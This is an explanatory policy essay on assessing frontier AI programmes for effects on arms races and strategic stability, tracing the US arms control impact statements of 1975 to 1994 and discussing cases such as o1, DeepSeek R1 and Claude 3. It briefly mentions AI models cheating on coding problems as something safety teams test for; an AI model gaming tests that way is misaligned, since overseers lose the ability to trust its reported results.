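# Assessing Frontier AI Development for Its Effects on Arms Races and Strategic Stability

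## What it means to assess an AI programme for race and stability effects

A race and stability assessment of an AI programme is a written judgement, made before a decision, of how the programme would change rivals' behaviour, their safety effort and the risk of war, compared with the realistic alternatives. The idea comes from weapons policy. Between 1975 and 1994, US law required similar analyses with the budget requests for certain weapons programmes. It is still an open question whether anyone should require them for the largest AI training programmes.

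Consider a fictional company whose board has to decide whether to commit 6 billion dollars to its next model. (All the figures below about the company and its rivals are fictional too.) Its safety team asks whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, whether it does what its users want or cheats on coding problems, and whether a foreign intelligence service could steal it. The team answers most of these questions by testing the model. Such tests don't show how others will respond to the investment, such as a competitor bringing its own training run forward or a foreign government starting to wonder what the new data centre is for.

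Testing also comes too late to help with those. On the day of the vote there is no model to test, but rivals can already respond to the announcement, the chip orders and the building site. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that large training clusters need construction and electricity on a scale outsiders can observe (in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

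### Programmes, races and baselines

The assessment covers a frontier AI programme, which is the planned work of building one of the most capable AI systems. The programme includes the computing capacity, the training, the developer's internal use of the system and its release. A rival may react to any of these, so an assessor who looks only at the release will miss some of the reaction.

An arms race is a build-up in which two or more rivals each expand or speed up their efforts because of what the others do. Two companies that both double their spending because customers want the product are not in an arms race by this definition, since if one stopped, the other might carry on as before. Writers on AI often use "race" more loosely. Kreps and colleagues let each contributor to their edited volume choose a meaning, and they point to an article that counts five separate races between the United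 States and China.

Competitive pressure is the incentive to move faster or spend less on safety for fear of falling behind a rival. Through this pressure, one developer's programme creates problems for other developers.

Finally, the baseline is what would probably happen if the programme did not go ahead, or went ahead in another form. Suppose the fictional company's main foreign rival would release its next model in 14 months if the board voted no, and in 11 months if the board voted yes with a public announcement. The announced programme would then bring the rival's release forward by 3 months. If a quieter version of the same programme would bring the release to month 13, then 2 of those 3 months come from the publicity and 1 from the programme itself. Assessors can only estimate the 14-month figure, and most disagreements about a programme's effects will probably be disagreements about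 the baseline.

### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up arms against each other (arms-race stability). The term comes from nuclear strategy, and its official sense dates from a US-Soviet joint statement of 1 June 1990. *Stability by Any Other Name* (McDowell, 2025) describes this as the first use of the term that both governments had agreed on.

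In the statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), the two governments listed means of achieving strategic stability rather than formally defining it: agreements that make nuclear forces better able to survive an attack, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike, and put offensive and defensive arms into "an appropriate relationship". They wanted fewer warheads on each missile, which makes sense because a missile with ten warheads is a tempting target, since a single hit destroys all ten. They promised to exchange yearly figures on planned changes to their arsenals. They also undertook to reduce the chance of nuclear war through accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough". The last item is the closest the statement comes to AI. Because the statement set out aims for future talks, it is a guide to what "strategic stability" meant in 1990 and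 not much more.

In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 observation that the fear of a surprise attack can itself create pressure to attack. If my weapons can destroy yours on the ground, you may prefer to fire before I do. Knowing that, I may prefer to fire before you. Acton argues that arms-race instability comes from the same fear, acting over a longer period. A state that doubts whether its forces would survive an attack can fire them within minutes, raise their alert level within hours, move them within months or build more of them over years. As an example of the slower kind of response, he cites Nikita Khrushchev, who learned in early 1962 that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. This seems to have been part of why he sent missiles to Cuba.

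An AI programme starts at the slow end of this scale, but it could matter at the fast end if people believed the resulting system could find hidden missiles or disable their communications.

Acton wants to keep the term narrow. He reports that Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START talks, heard people use it in at least two broader senses: the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states, and a world of generally peaceful relations. Acton objects that such broad usage leaves people who argue about missile defence talking past each other. His objection applies to AI too. Almost anything a powerful technology does to the world economy will disturb "stability" in the broadest sense, and an assessment that counted all of it would be useless for deciding about one programme. The original nuclear wording needs some loosening, since a state might build up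 computing capacity instead of warheads and might strike with a cyberattack, but it can keep its core idea of an incentive to strike or to build up out of fear of a rival.

American officials mostly use the narrow sense of "strategic stability". Chinese usage differs, though it is hard to say by how much. Acton found that much of the Chinese literature treats balance (*pingheng*) and symmetry (*duicheng*) as part of the concept, which led some Chinese analysts to doubt that it could apply to two countries as unequal as China and the United States. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that others speak of an "asymmetric strategic stability" that rests on mutual vulnerability. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) noted that "arms race" also has different connotations for Chinese and American experts.

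China and Russia issued their own joint statement on global strategic stability in May 2025. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), its "core principle" is the link between offensive and defensive strategic arms, which was one item among several in the 1990 text. The complaint behind this principle would be familiar to an American strategist. *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) reports that the two governments accused Washington of using a missile shield to acquire a first-strike capability. The statement also mentions a need for further cooperation on military uses of AI, according to Interfax (2025).

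Russia's own usage is looser still. McDowell reads Russian doctrine as treating political upheaval in neighbouring states, and even control over information within Russia, as matters of strategic stability. On that reading, the Russian government could consider a chatbot destabilising even if it had no military use.

An assessor therefore needs to state which sense the assessment uses and work out what the rival government would regard as destabilising, because the rival will act on its own definition. A Chinese expert's paper for Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* observes that security experts in both countries are highly sensitive to changes on the other side and less so to changes on their own. An assessor judging their own country's programme will tend to find it less alarming than foreigners do, and so may underestimate how the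 rival will react.

The narrow sense also leaves out preventive attacks, which a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Such an attack can happen without a crisis or any fear that the other side is about to fire. Karl Mueller, a defence analyst who writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes it from a pre-emptive attack, in which the attacker tries to strike before an expected attack. He says a preventive attack could use cyberattacks or sabotage as well as missiles, and could target data centres, chip factories, power supply or researchers. Brundage uses "preemptive" for strikes that would stop a rival from completing a powerful AI system, as do Katzke and Futerman, but in Mueller's terms these strikes are preventive. The difference matters because hotlines and lower alert levels may calm a state that fears an imminent attack, but they do little for one that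 fears it will be permanently weaker in three years.

### Three effects to keep apart

An assessor has to estimate how a programme affects its rivals' pace, the care they take, and the risk of war. A single measure of "racing" would hide differences between these effects, because one can change without the others. A rival can speed up by buying more chips without cutting its safety testing. It can also take less care without speeding up, by keeping its release date and moving people from testing to product work. Either change may leave the risk of war unchanged if no government thinks its security is at stake.

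The three can point in different directions. Suppose the fictional company adopts the public version of its programme and publishes the size of its training run, its schedule and its test results. The foreign rival, alarmed, brings its release forward from month 14 to month 11 and cuts its safety testing from ten weeks to six. Pace and care have both worsened, but the rival's government can see from the published results that the model is nowhere near threatening its nuclear forces, and it relaxes. Under the quiet version, the rival brings its release forward only to month 13 and keeps its ten weeks of testing, but its government finds a huge unexplained data centre in satellite pictures and assumes that the programme threatens those forces.

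Each half of this example has a serious defender. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before very capable AI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's abilities and intentions, and that faster development could therefore steady relations. Her argument depends on rivals being able to see information such as benchmark results and the scale of training. She admits that a state may be at a disadvantage if it shares this information and its rival does not.

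Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is the danger. He notes that in 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change but doubts they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with problems they could easily have found.

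Kreps and Brundage could both be right about the same programme, because her claim is mainly about the risk of war and his evidence is mainly about care. Neither measures what any single programme did to a rival.

### Structural risk

Tests of individual models miss race and stability effects because they reflect a narrow view of how AI causes harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most discussion of AI risk had sorted harms into misuse, where someone uses a system for a bad purpose, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Both categories describe the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which is harm that no single actor intends or causes alone and that comes from how a technology changes the situation in which people compete.

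Their main illustration is the First World War. On one well-known account, European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that mobilisation had to be fast and all-or-nothing, which pushed governments into a general war even though they mostly wanted to defend themselves. The trains ran as their builders intended, and no one misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as the authors say, so the case shows what a structural cause would look like but is weak evidence of how common such causes are.

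Structure can also work in the other direction, by affecting the people who build the technology. In one documented case, competitive pressure led engineers to take less care. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, so a better vision system would not have helped. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jerky braking would make the car look bad next to competitors', and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close the unit.

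The evidence on the risk of war is thinner. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) collects possibilities from the literature for how AI might make conflict more likely without any misuse. AI could expose hidden nuclear launchers, hide the origin of an attack, or make war easier to start by giving attackers a few vulnerable data centres to target. The political scientist James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts the most alarming of these because a disarming strike would need thousands of untested steps to go right at once. But he accepts that states fearing such a strike might make costly and dangerous changes to their own forces, which would itself be a structural effect.

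A model can pass every test for misuse and accidents and still affect arms races and strategic stability. Its effects may even be larger, because competitors have more reason to worry about a reliable, capable model than a flawed one.

Structural risk creates a problem for anyone assessing programmes one at a time. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if one actor behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. If they are right, an honest assessor who compares a single programme with its baseline may keep finding an effect close to zero.

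In another made-up example, five companies each test their models for ten weeks, and each will cut this to six if it sees any other company do so. The first company to cut loses 4 weeks of its own testing and causes the other four to cut 16 more between them. Once all five are at six weeks, any one of them could go back to ten and the others would stay at six, because each would still see competitors at six. An assessor who examined the five programmes separately at that point would find that no company's testing schedule had any effect on its rivals. But if all five went back together, they would regain 20 weeks. Katzke and Futerman describe the race between states towards superintelligence in similar terms, as a "trust dilemma" in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it believes the other will. So the assessor has to estimate both what changes if this programme alone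 is different and what changes if its rivals adopt the same restraint.

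## The United States arms control impact statements, 1975 to 1994

US law required analyses of weapons programmes, known as arms control impact statements, from November 1975 until Congress repealed the requirement in April 1994. The legal scholar David Koplow, in *Un-Repeal* (Michigan Journal of Environmental & Administrative Law, 2022), calls the requirement a conspicuous failure that took up a great deal of officials' time and hardly ever changed an outcome.

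The most detailed account of what went wrong is *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement* (Staats, 1977), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office. It draws on interviews with officials at the five bodies most involved in the first two sets of statements, so it is better evidence of why the scheme started badly than of why it never recovered.

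### How Congress arrived at Section 36

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency advised the president on arms control and supported American negotiators. By 1974 many in Congress felt that the agency had lost influence and doubted that the executive branch gave arms control proper weight when buying weapons.

In January 1975 Representative Clement Zablocki and five colleagues introduced a bill to change this. Thirty days before requesting money for a programme, a department would have to send the agency a detailed statement on the programme's effects and the alternatives to it. The agency's director would then have thirty days to write his own appraisal. Congress would receive both documents.

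The Pentagon objected strongly. Its general counsel, Hoffmann (1975), warned the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee that private citizens could use the statements to challenge defence policy in court, as they were already doing under environmental law. He also feared that a programme would need a new statement at every stage from research to modernisation.

In a White House memo from the same month, filed with Hoffmann's letter, Les Janka of the National Security Council staff predicted that the bill would turn the arms control agency into an adversary of the departments it depended on for information. Those departments would then hand over only what the law specified, so Congress might end up knowing less. He also thought that Congress could focus on whether each statement was adequate and neglect the weapons themselves. The State Department and the arms control agency expected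 Congress to pass something anyway and wanted to negotiate a milder version, but Henry Kissinger sided with the Pentagon in opposing impact statements in any form.

Congress passed a weaker version that November, as Section 36 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act. It required the executive branch to send a single agreed statement, without a mandatory section on alternatives or a separate appraisal from the agency. A committee could still ask the agency's director for advice about a programme, but Staats doubted that the director could publicly disagree with the executive branch's agreed position. The section's last clause barred the courts from enforcing its requirements.

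### The three triggers

Section 36 covered three kinds of programme:

- work on nuclear weapons, or on facilities and vehicles meant mainly for delivering them, whatever it cost;
- other programmes for weapons, ammunition or military facilities that would cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million in a year;
- any other programme involving "weapons systems or technology" that might significantly affect arms control.

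The first two triggers were automatic. Under the third, the agency could demand information and write its own analysis, but a statement went to Congress only if the National Security Council agreed that the effect would be significant. In the first year, the agency analysed several programmes that it thought significant, but none of these analyses led to a statement. Every statement that had reached Congress by the time of the audit concerned a programme above one of the cost thresholds.

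Those thresholds were a poor guide to danger. Officials told Staats that a strict reading would require a statement for a routine ammunition order, while a cheap biological weapon could fall below the thresholds. A department could also split a large programme to avoid a statement, although the auditors saw no sign that anyone had done so deliberately.

### The first two rounds

The law did not say who should write the statements. For the first round, the agencies agreed that the programmes' sponsors would write them. The sponsors were the Defense Department and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which was responsible for nuclear warheads. The arms control agency would comment on the drafts. The State Department, the budget office and the CIA would review them, and the National Security Council staff would settle disputes.

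The arms control agency counted at least 70 programmes that met the legal test, but Congress received only 16 statements in August 1976. Most were a single paragraph long and overwhelmingly favourable. Congress had already authorised the defence budget and was about to take its final vote on funding. Officials were partly justified in covering so few programmes, because the law had passed late in the budget cycle and some members of Congress had agreed that they should analyse a few thoroughly. But they never told Congress why they had picked these 16, and most of the statements were too short to be thorough.

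For the second round, the agencies could not agree on a procedure. By November 1976 neither sponsor had produced a draft, so a member of the National Security Council staff wrote the defence statements from the arms control agency's internal analyses. Congress received 26 statements in January 1977 and a list of 76 other programmes that met the legal test but, according to the executive branch, had no apparent impact.

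Much of that list is easy to accept, such as fleet tugs, field radios and spare parts for aircraft. But it also includes howitzers that could fire nuclear shells, research into better re-entry vehicles for ballistic missiles, high-energy lasers, and a strategic missile for bombers to fire at military and urban-industrial targets. The Congressional Research Service concluded that roughly half of the 76 programmes needed a statement. By that count, the executive branch had covered 26 of the about 64 programmes that needed one, or 40 per cent. The Service also named numerous other programmes that were missing from the list.

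One of the 26 statements, on the air-launched cruise missile, illustrates their quality. The missile would let bombers attack from farther away. The statement argued that this supported stability by keeping older bombers useful as a deterrent, and that the missile added little to either side's ability to strike first because bombers took so long to arrive. It admitted that the missile's range would be hard to verify under a treaty, since a country could extend it undetected by changing the flight path or the fuel load. These points were relevant, but the statement did not estimate how the Soviet Union would respond or compare the missile with other ways of keeping the bombers useful. It closed by pointing out that American cruise missile technology could offset Soviet numbers, which was a reason to build the missile but presumably also a reason for the Soviet government to react to it.

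### Why the statements were so thin

Defense officials told the auditors that the people drafting a statement were usually trying to get the programme funded and expected critics to use anything negative against it, so they disclosed as little as possible. One official complained that Congress had asked the department to shoot itself in the foot and was now unhappy that it wouldn't.

This conflict of interest was real, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In the second round the raw material came from the arms control agency, which had no weapons programmes of its own to defend, and Staats saw little difference in quality. His auditors also compared ten of the agency's internal analyses with the versions that went to Congress. The internal versions were longer and more detailed, but they contained little more analysis, and only a few included extra criticism of the programme. The sample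 is small, and the agency might have written differently for Congress than for its own director. Still, the comparison suggests that a more neutral author would not have been enough to fix the statements.

The authors also had no agreed method. The agencies had settled on only three criteria: a programme's effect on international negotiations, its consistency with executive branch policy, and its compliance with existing agreements. The second is close to circular, because the executive branch was already asking Congress to fund the programme. The arms control agency did draft something better, a set of seven questions for its analysts. They asked whether a programme would:

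1. be consistent with the arms control obligations the country had already accepted;
2. be consistent with reaching agreement in current negotiations;
3. make crises less unstable, by strengthening deterrence, improving warning, raising the threshold for nuclear use, or improving command and communications;
4. fit the military's requirements for its forces;
5. reduce the instability and uncertainty that come from new technology;
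6. reduce uncertainty about how many weapons a side had deployed and what they were for;
7. reduce the level of potential violence.

The agency never formally adopted these seven questions, though some analysts said they had used them. The third question is about crisis stability, and the fifth may have been meant to address arms-race stability. But as the auditors list them, none covers what the Soviet Union would build in response or how soon, so an analyst could have answered all seven without saying anything about an arms race.

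Defense officials and the arms control agency disagreed about what the law required. Defense officials thought a "complete statement" could be short, and that "negotiations" meant formal talks already under way. The agency wanted longer statements that also considered which future agreements a programme might make possible or rule out. The Pentagon's reading prevailed on both points. This mattered because a weapon is easiest to change early in its development, before anyone has started negotiating about it.

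Nobody had overall responsibility for the quality of the impact statements. The arms control agency was the obvious candidate, but its officials did not want the job. They considered the negotiations with the Soviet Union more important. They needed the Pentagon's cooperation for those negotiations and were unwilling to risk it by criticising the Pentagon's programmes in writing.

The requirement may even have reduced the agency's access to information. One of its officials said that the Pentagon used to answer questions over the telephone, but now wanted a meeting to discuss exactly what the agency needed and why. Analysts who had once received copies of documents could sometimes only read them, and sometimes could not take notes. Janka had predicted something like this in 1975. It was an easy prediction for the administration to make, because the departments that opposed the law also controlled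 the documents. One Defense official, however, thought the law gave the Pentagon more reason to share information, because providing a full picture was the best way to get a fair appraisal. The agency could appeal when the Pentagon refused a request, but it was reluctant to use up goodwill on impact statements.

The agency's director testified in April 1977 that his staff had spent 6,400 hours on the second round of statements, or about 250 hours for each statement of a few paragraphs. They spent much of that time arguing with other agencies about what the law meant.

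Staats still thought the idea was worth keeping. His draft report proposed that Congress write the agencies' roles into the law and that the arms control agency develop criteria for choosing and analysing programmes. The new Carter administration accepted most of the criticism. It promised that the agency would write the next set of statements and that an interagency group would draw up criteria. Staats agreed to hold off on changes to the law to see whether this worked.

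### Dual-use technology

The agencies had meanwhile disagreed over whether the law covered civilian technology. Its third trigger referred to "weapons systems or technology". The Pentagon and the energy officials read "technology" as weapons technology, while the arms control agency read it as any technology that might affect arms control. The broader reading would allow the agency to ask for statements on civilian satellites, peaceful nuclear explosions, or the use of lasers to separate uranium isotopes.

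The Department of Energy asked the Justice Department whether the section covered the breeder reactor, a civilian reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. Larry Hammond, a Justice Department lawyer, took the narrower view of the section in the department's February 1978 opinion, *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (22 U.S.C. § 2576)* (1978). He reasoned that the rest of the section dealt with weapons, and that writers commonly put one adjective in front of two nouns to avoid repeating it. He also found that the House had understood the section this way in 1975. Representative Simon had proposed an amendment requiring reports on transfers of nuclear material to other countries, and the chair had ruled it out of order because the section concerned defence systems.

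Congress reversed the result less than six months later. *Public Law 95-338* (1978) replaced the disputed phrase with "technology with potential military application or weapons systems", which put "technology" first so that the adjective could no longer be read as modifying it. The new wording was so broad that it would cover most advanced computing, including the training of a large AI model, if a government agency was asking Congress for the money. The law would not have applied to a company spending its own funds.

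Even after the amendment, a civilian programme needed a statement only if the National Security Council found its effects significant. The Council had already declined to require statements for several nuclear energy projects that the agency had raised, partly because its staff thought the process should not include civilian technology.

The same amendment allowed a single statement to cover a group of related programmes. Critics had complained that the original approach examined each weapon separately, when its effect might depend on what else the country was deploying. Grouping helps because several programmes can together provoke a response that none would provoke alone, but it still leaves out what would change if rivals showed the same restraint. Congress also required a public version of every classified statement.

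### Did later statements improve?

The third round, for the 1979 budget, tested the new arrangement. In the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Interagency Review of the Fiscal Year 1979 Arms Control Impact Statements* (1977), the agency's director, Paul Warnke, said that sponsors would supply each programme's description and costs, and his staff would write the analysis. He expected 32 papers covering about 72 programmes, and he asked other agencies to raise important issues with the drafts rather than rewrite them line by line.

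GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978) compared the statements Congress received on 13 March 1978 with the budget. It found that 300 budget items met the legal criteria for a statement and that the statements covered about half of them. The agency had judged some of the missing items insignificant and had overlooked others. Energy officials had not given the agency their complete budget, and it had worked from the previous year's budget figures.

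| Budget year | Reached Congress | Who wrote the first drafts | Statements | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | August 1976 | The programmes' sponsors | 16 | At least 70 programmes eligible |
| 1978 | January 1977 | National Security Council staff, from the arms control agency's analyses; energy officials for warheads | 26 | 76 more programmes listed as having no impact |
| 1979 | March 1978 | Arms control agency | 32 planned | About half of 300 eligible budget items |

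The last column shows that the agencies still had no reliable list of what they were supposed to assess. It doesn't show a trend, because it mixes programmes with budget items.

The statements got longer. In the edition for the 1982 budget, the discussion of intercontinental missiles ran from page 26 to page 71. It had room for arguments that would not fit in a paragraph, but its length alone is little indication of whether anyone used it.

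### The neutron warhead and the MX missile

The neutron warhead is an obvious place to look for evidence that an impact statement ever changed a decision. It was a small nuclear weapon for short-range rockets and artillery, with less blast and more radiation than the weapons it would replace. It became a public controversy in June 1977, when the Washington Post discovered the money for it in the budget. According to *The Neutron Warhead*, a later account of the press coverage, the Post reported that neither President Carter nor his defence secretary had known the money was there.

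The early impact statements covered an eight-inch nuclear shell and its warhead, according to Staats. The shell was one of the two weapons that might carry the new radiation feature. Congress received the second set of statements two days before Carter took office. Whatever the statements contained about radiation, Carter evidently did not learn of the issue from them.

After the story broke, the arms control agency warned the White House that producing the warhead could jeopardise the strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Weapon 'threat to S.A.L.T.'*. In the debate over the warhead, Senator John Heinz cited the impact-statement requirement as one of the safeguards Congress had created against hasty decisions, in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Neutron Bomb*.

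In April 1978 Carter put off production. His *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (1978) said the final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint in weapons programmes. It is hard to credit Section 36 with the delay, even though arms control appears to have influenced it. Viola's *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* concludes that Carter thought the political disadvantages outweighed the military advantages. The agency could also have given its warning without the law, since advising the president was already its job. The delay had limited effect. In March 1980 Carter told the premier of Bavaria that the United States was still building the weapon, and in 1981 President Reagan decided to produce it and keep it in storage.

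Predictions of the rival's response also differed widely. Two months after Carter's decision, the Senate Armed Services Committee argued that deploying the warhead would lead Eastern European governments to emphasise conventional arms and slow the growth of their nuclear forces, according to NZPA's *Neutron bomb support*. Critics expected the weapon to make nuclear war more likely. An official statement would have been useful if it had explained which prediction the evidence supported and why.

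For the MX, a large intercontinental missile, Congress got a better kind of analysis from its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The military had to base the missile where a Soviet attack could not easily destroy it. OTA's *MX Missile Basing* compares the possible ways of doing this, using the same assumptions for each, and covers cost, schedule and survivability as well as arms control and stability. It shows, for example, that the proposed SALT II treaty would rule out basing the missiles on surface ships or lake beds but leave most other options open.

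This was much closer to what the 1975 bill had asked for. A member of Congress who had already accepted the MX could still choose a less destabilising version. It also resembled one of Staats's suggested alternatives, that Congress do its own analyses with data from the executive branch. (Another was to set aside a percentage of the funding for large research projects with possible military uses to study how they might affect arms control.) An independent office had less reason to defend the programme, although it still depended on the military for much of its information.

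### The comparison with environmental impact statements

Koplow asks why arms control impact statements, which lasted about a decade and a half, failed when the environmental impact statements they copied had done so well. Since 1970, US agencies have had to write environmental impact statements for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. Other levels of government and many other countries adopted the practice, and it became a normal part of planning projects such as dams and highways.

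The two laws had different requirements. An environmental statement must describe alternatives to a proposed action and any irreversible commitment of resources. *NEPA and Federal Policymaking* (1972), an early legal commentary, described the duty to examine alternatives as the part of the process most important to making good policy. Zablocki's original bill had included a similar duty, but Section 36 did not.

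Environmental law also handled minor cases more sensibly. An agency can exclude whole categories of routine action in advance. If it is unsure about a case, it can write a short assessment and then either prepare a full statement or publish a finding of no significant impact, with reasons that readers can dispute. The arms control list of 76 programmes, by contrast, included a brief description of each but no reasons for thinking that it had no impact.

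Outsiders also have a part in the environmental process. Agencies publish draft statements for comment, and citizens who think a statement has missed an important effect can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Much more than you ever wanted to know about NEPA* explains. They filed 189 such cases in 1974. A court can make an agency redo the analysis, so the people writing a statement have a reason to take it seriously even if they dislike the exercise. Section 36 gave the people writing arms control impact statements no such reason, and Congress's only easy remedy for a bad statement was to withhold money from a weapon it might want.

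Still, the environmental record gives only mixed support for involving the courts. By the mid-1970s agencies and applicants were complaining about long documents and slow decisions. Some agencies made their short assessments nearly as long as full statements in case a judge ordered a full statement. The wide adoption of environmental statements shows that governments found them workable, but not that the statements led to better decisions.

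Courts would also have found statements about weapons harder to review than statements about the environment. A judge can often tell whether an agency forgot to consider a river, but it is much less clear how a judge could tell whether an agency had properly considered the reaction of the Soviet general staff, especially when the evidence was secret. Hoffmann's worry about lawsuits was self-interested, but the number of environmental cases suggests that it was reasonable. Public comment would have been easier to adopt, since it can work without lawsuits and with unclassified versions of the statements. Congress took a step toward this in 1978 by requiring unclassified versions, but by then the agencies were already in the habit of writing as little as they could.

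Koplow wants to bring the statements back in modified form, using lessons from places where similar systems worked. He wants the government to treat arms control as part of national security, officials to analyse major weapons decisions more broadly and systematically, and Congress and the public to get the results in time to influence those decisions. The first two rounds suggest that timing deserves particular attention, because even an excellent statement delivered in August 1976 would have come too late to do much good.

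### What survives in American law

When Congress repealed the statements in 1994, it kept the other half of Section 36. Agencies must still give detailed information about the same kinds of programme to the Secretary of State, who took over this role from the head of the arms control agency when a reorganisation took effect in 1999. According to the U.S. Code's *Arms control information* (2021), the thresholds are still $250 million and $50 million and have not been adjusted for inflation since 1975. The 1994 repeal also removed the bar on court review, though no statements remained for a court to review.

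Zablocki's bill contained another idea that lasted longer. It would have required officials who license arms exports to consider whether a sale would contribute to an arms race, make conflict more likely or worse, or hinder arms control agreements. A version of this test, with weapons of mass destruction and terrorism added to the list, is now in the Arms Export Control Act at 22 U.S.C. 2778(a)(2). Officials only have to "take into account" these effects and may still approve the sale. The test does not apply to weapons the United States builds for itself.

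## Arguments for and against assessing frontier AI this way

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to assess AI training programmes for their effects on arms races and strategic stability, and no government or company is known to have adopted such assessments. Several people have proposed parts of the idea, and Congress has put a few related duties into law.

The closest method comes from the physicist Jürgen Altmann, whose *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control* (2026) describes four steps for assessing a new military technology before armed forces acquire it. Researchers first work out what the technology could physically do. Second, they ask how armed forces would probably use it, and against which targets. Third, they check a list of possible consequences, including destabilising the military situation and speeding up an arms race. Fourth, if they find harmful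 consequences, they look for possible limits on the technology and ways to verify those limits. Altmann expects some harmful consequences from military AI, which could leave less time for warning and reaction. But his method assesses a kind of technology rather than one developer's programme, and ideally it leads to treaty negotiations, which would not help a board that has to vote next month.

Other proposals concern the military use of finished models. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command control and communications* (2024) sets out the basis for assessing models that nuclear-armed states might build into their command systems. According to Responsible Statecraft, a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require senior defence officials to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, such as lethal targeting, and to notify Congress. Both would apply only once someone wants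 to use a model, and by then rivals may have been reacting to its development for months.

Congress came closer to this kind of assessment in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the committee must report by 31 January 2027 on where advanced AI is heading, how it might affect military operations and what adversaries may do with it. The required topics do not include how adversaries might react to American programmes. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before the deadline. At the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up.

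The same act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by 2028. It defines these as systems with at least 500 users a year and leaves out those still in research and development, so a very powerful model with few users could go unassessed.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines safety policies of the kind Brundage noted, which allow an AI company to use weaker safeguards if its rivals do. Companies with such policies already consider what a rival's release allows them to do. A race and stability assessment would also cover what their own releases will allow rivals to do.

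Outside AI, NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* suggests that Congress could require a report with any decision to raise American nuclear forces above the limits of New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026. Such reports would be closer to the old impact statements because each would accompany a particular decision.

The case for doing something similar with AI programmes depends on four premises:

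1. one programme can change what rivals do;
2. assessors can foresee the change well enough;
3. a written assessment can alter the decision;
4. the gain is worth the cost in delay, disclosure and lost position.

### Can one programme change what rivals do?

The best-known candidate is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked and redirected their efforts. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Meta then reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques.

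Arbel and Tokson also describe more direct ways for knowledge to leak. One is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

A rival can learn from a frontier AI programme as well as fear it, and both can speed up the rival's own work. An assessor who looked only for alarm in Beijing would miss the learning, which may have the larger effect.

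The obvious objection is that DeepSeek would have developed R1 even without o1. The four months between the two releases don't tell us how much later R1 would have appeared if o1 hadn't existed. Researchers had long speculated that using more computation when answering would help, and DeepSeek may already have been working on it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought R1 was about what to expect from a developer catching up over time. If he is right, R1 is weak evidence that o1 in particular made a difference, although catching up is easier when there is someone to copy.

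The premise can still hold despite this objection, because it doesn't require every programme to have an effect. Accurate assessments will find little or no effect for many programmes, but a programme that proves a new method works is more likely to change rivals' plans than one that matches models already on sale.

### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded developer, released its Claude 3 models in March 2024. Some people worried about AI safety said the release was bad for "race dynamics". In *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*, Riggs (2024) suggested this could mean that OpenAI would test its next model less before releasing it, or move resources from safety research into making its models more capable.

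Riggs considered what would happen if OpenAI released its next model three months earlier because of Claude 3. The time would have to come from the initial training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, safety testing, or product development. OpenAI needed to beat Claude 3, so it was unlikely to cut training, and cuts to safety testing or product development were more plausible. Riggs noted that few people expected the next model to be catastrophic, so shorter testing might do little harm at first, but it could set a precedent for later, more dangerous models. It could also backfire on OpenAI if a badly behaved model caused a scandal and the company responded by testing more.

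Riggs doubted that Claude 3 would bring OpenAI's next release forward at all, because the new models were not far ahead of the competition. Google had already published its results for Gemini Ultra, so only the pressure that Claude 3 added counted. He would have worried more if Anthropic had released something as good as whatever OpenAI was planning for the following January. He thought Anthropic's place near the front had done some good, since it probably encouraged OpenAI to publish its own safety policy.

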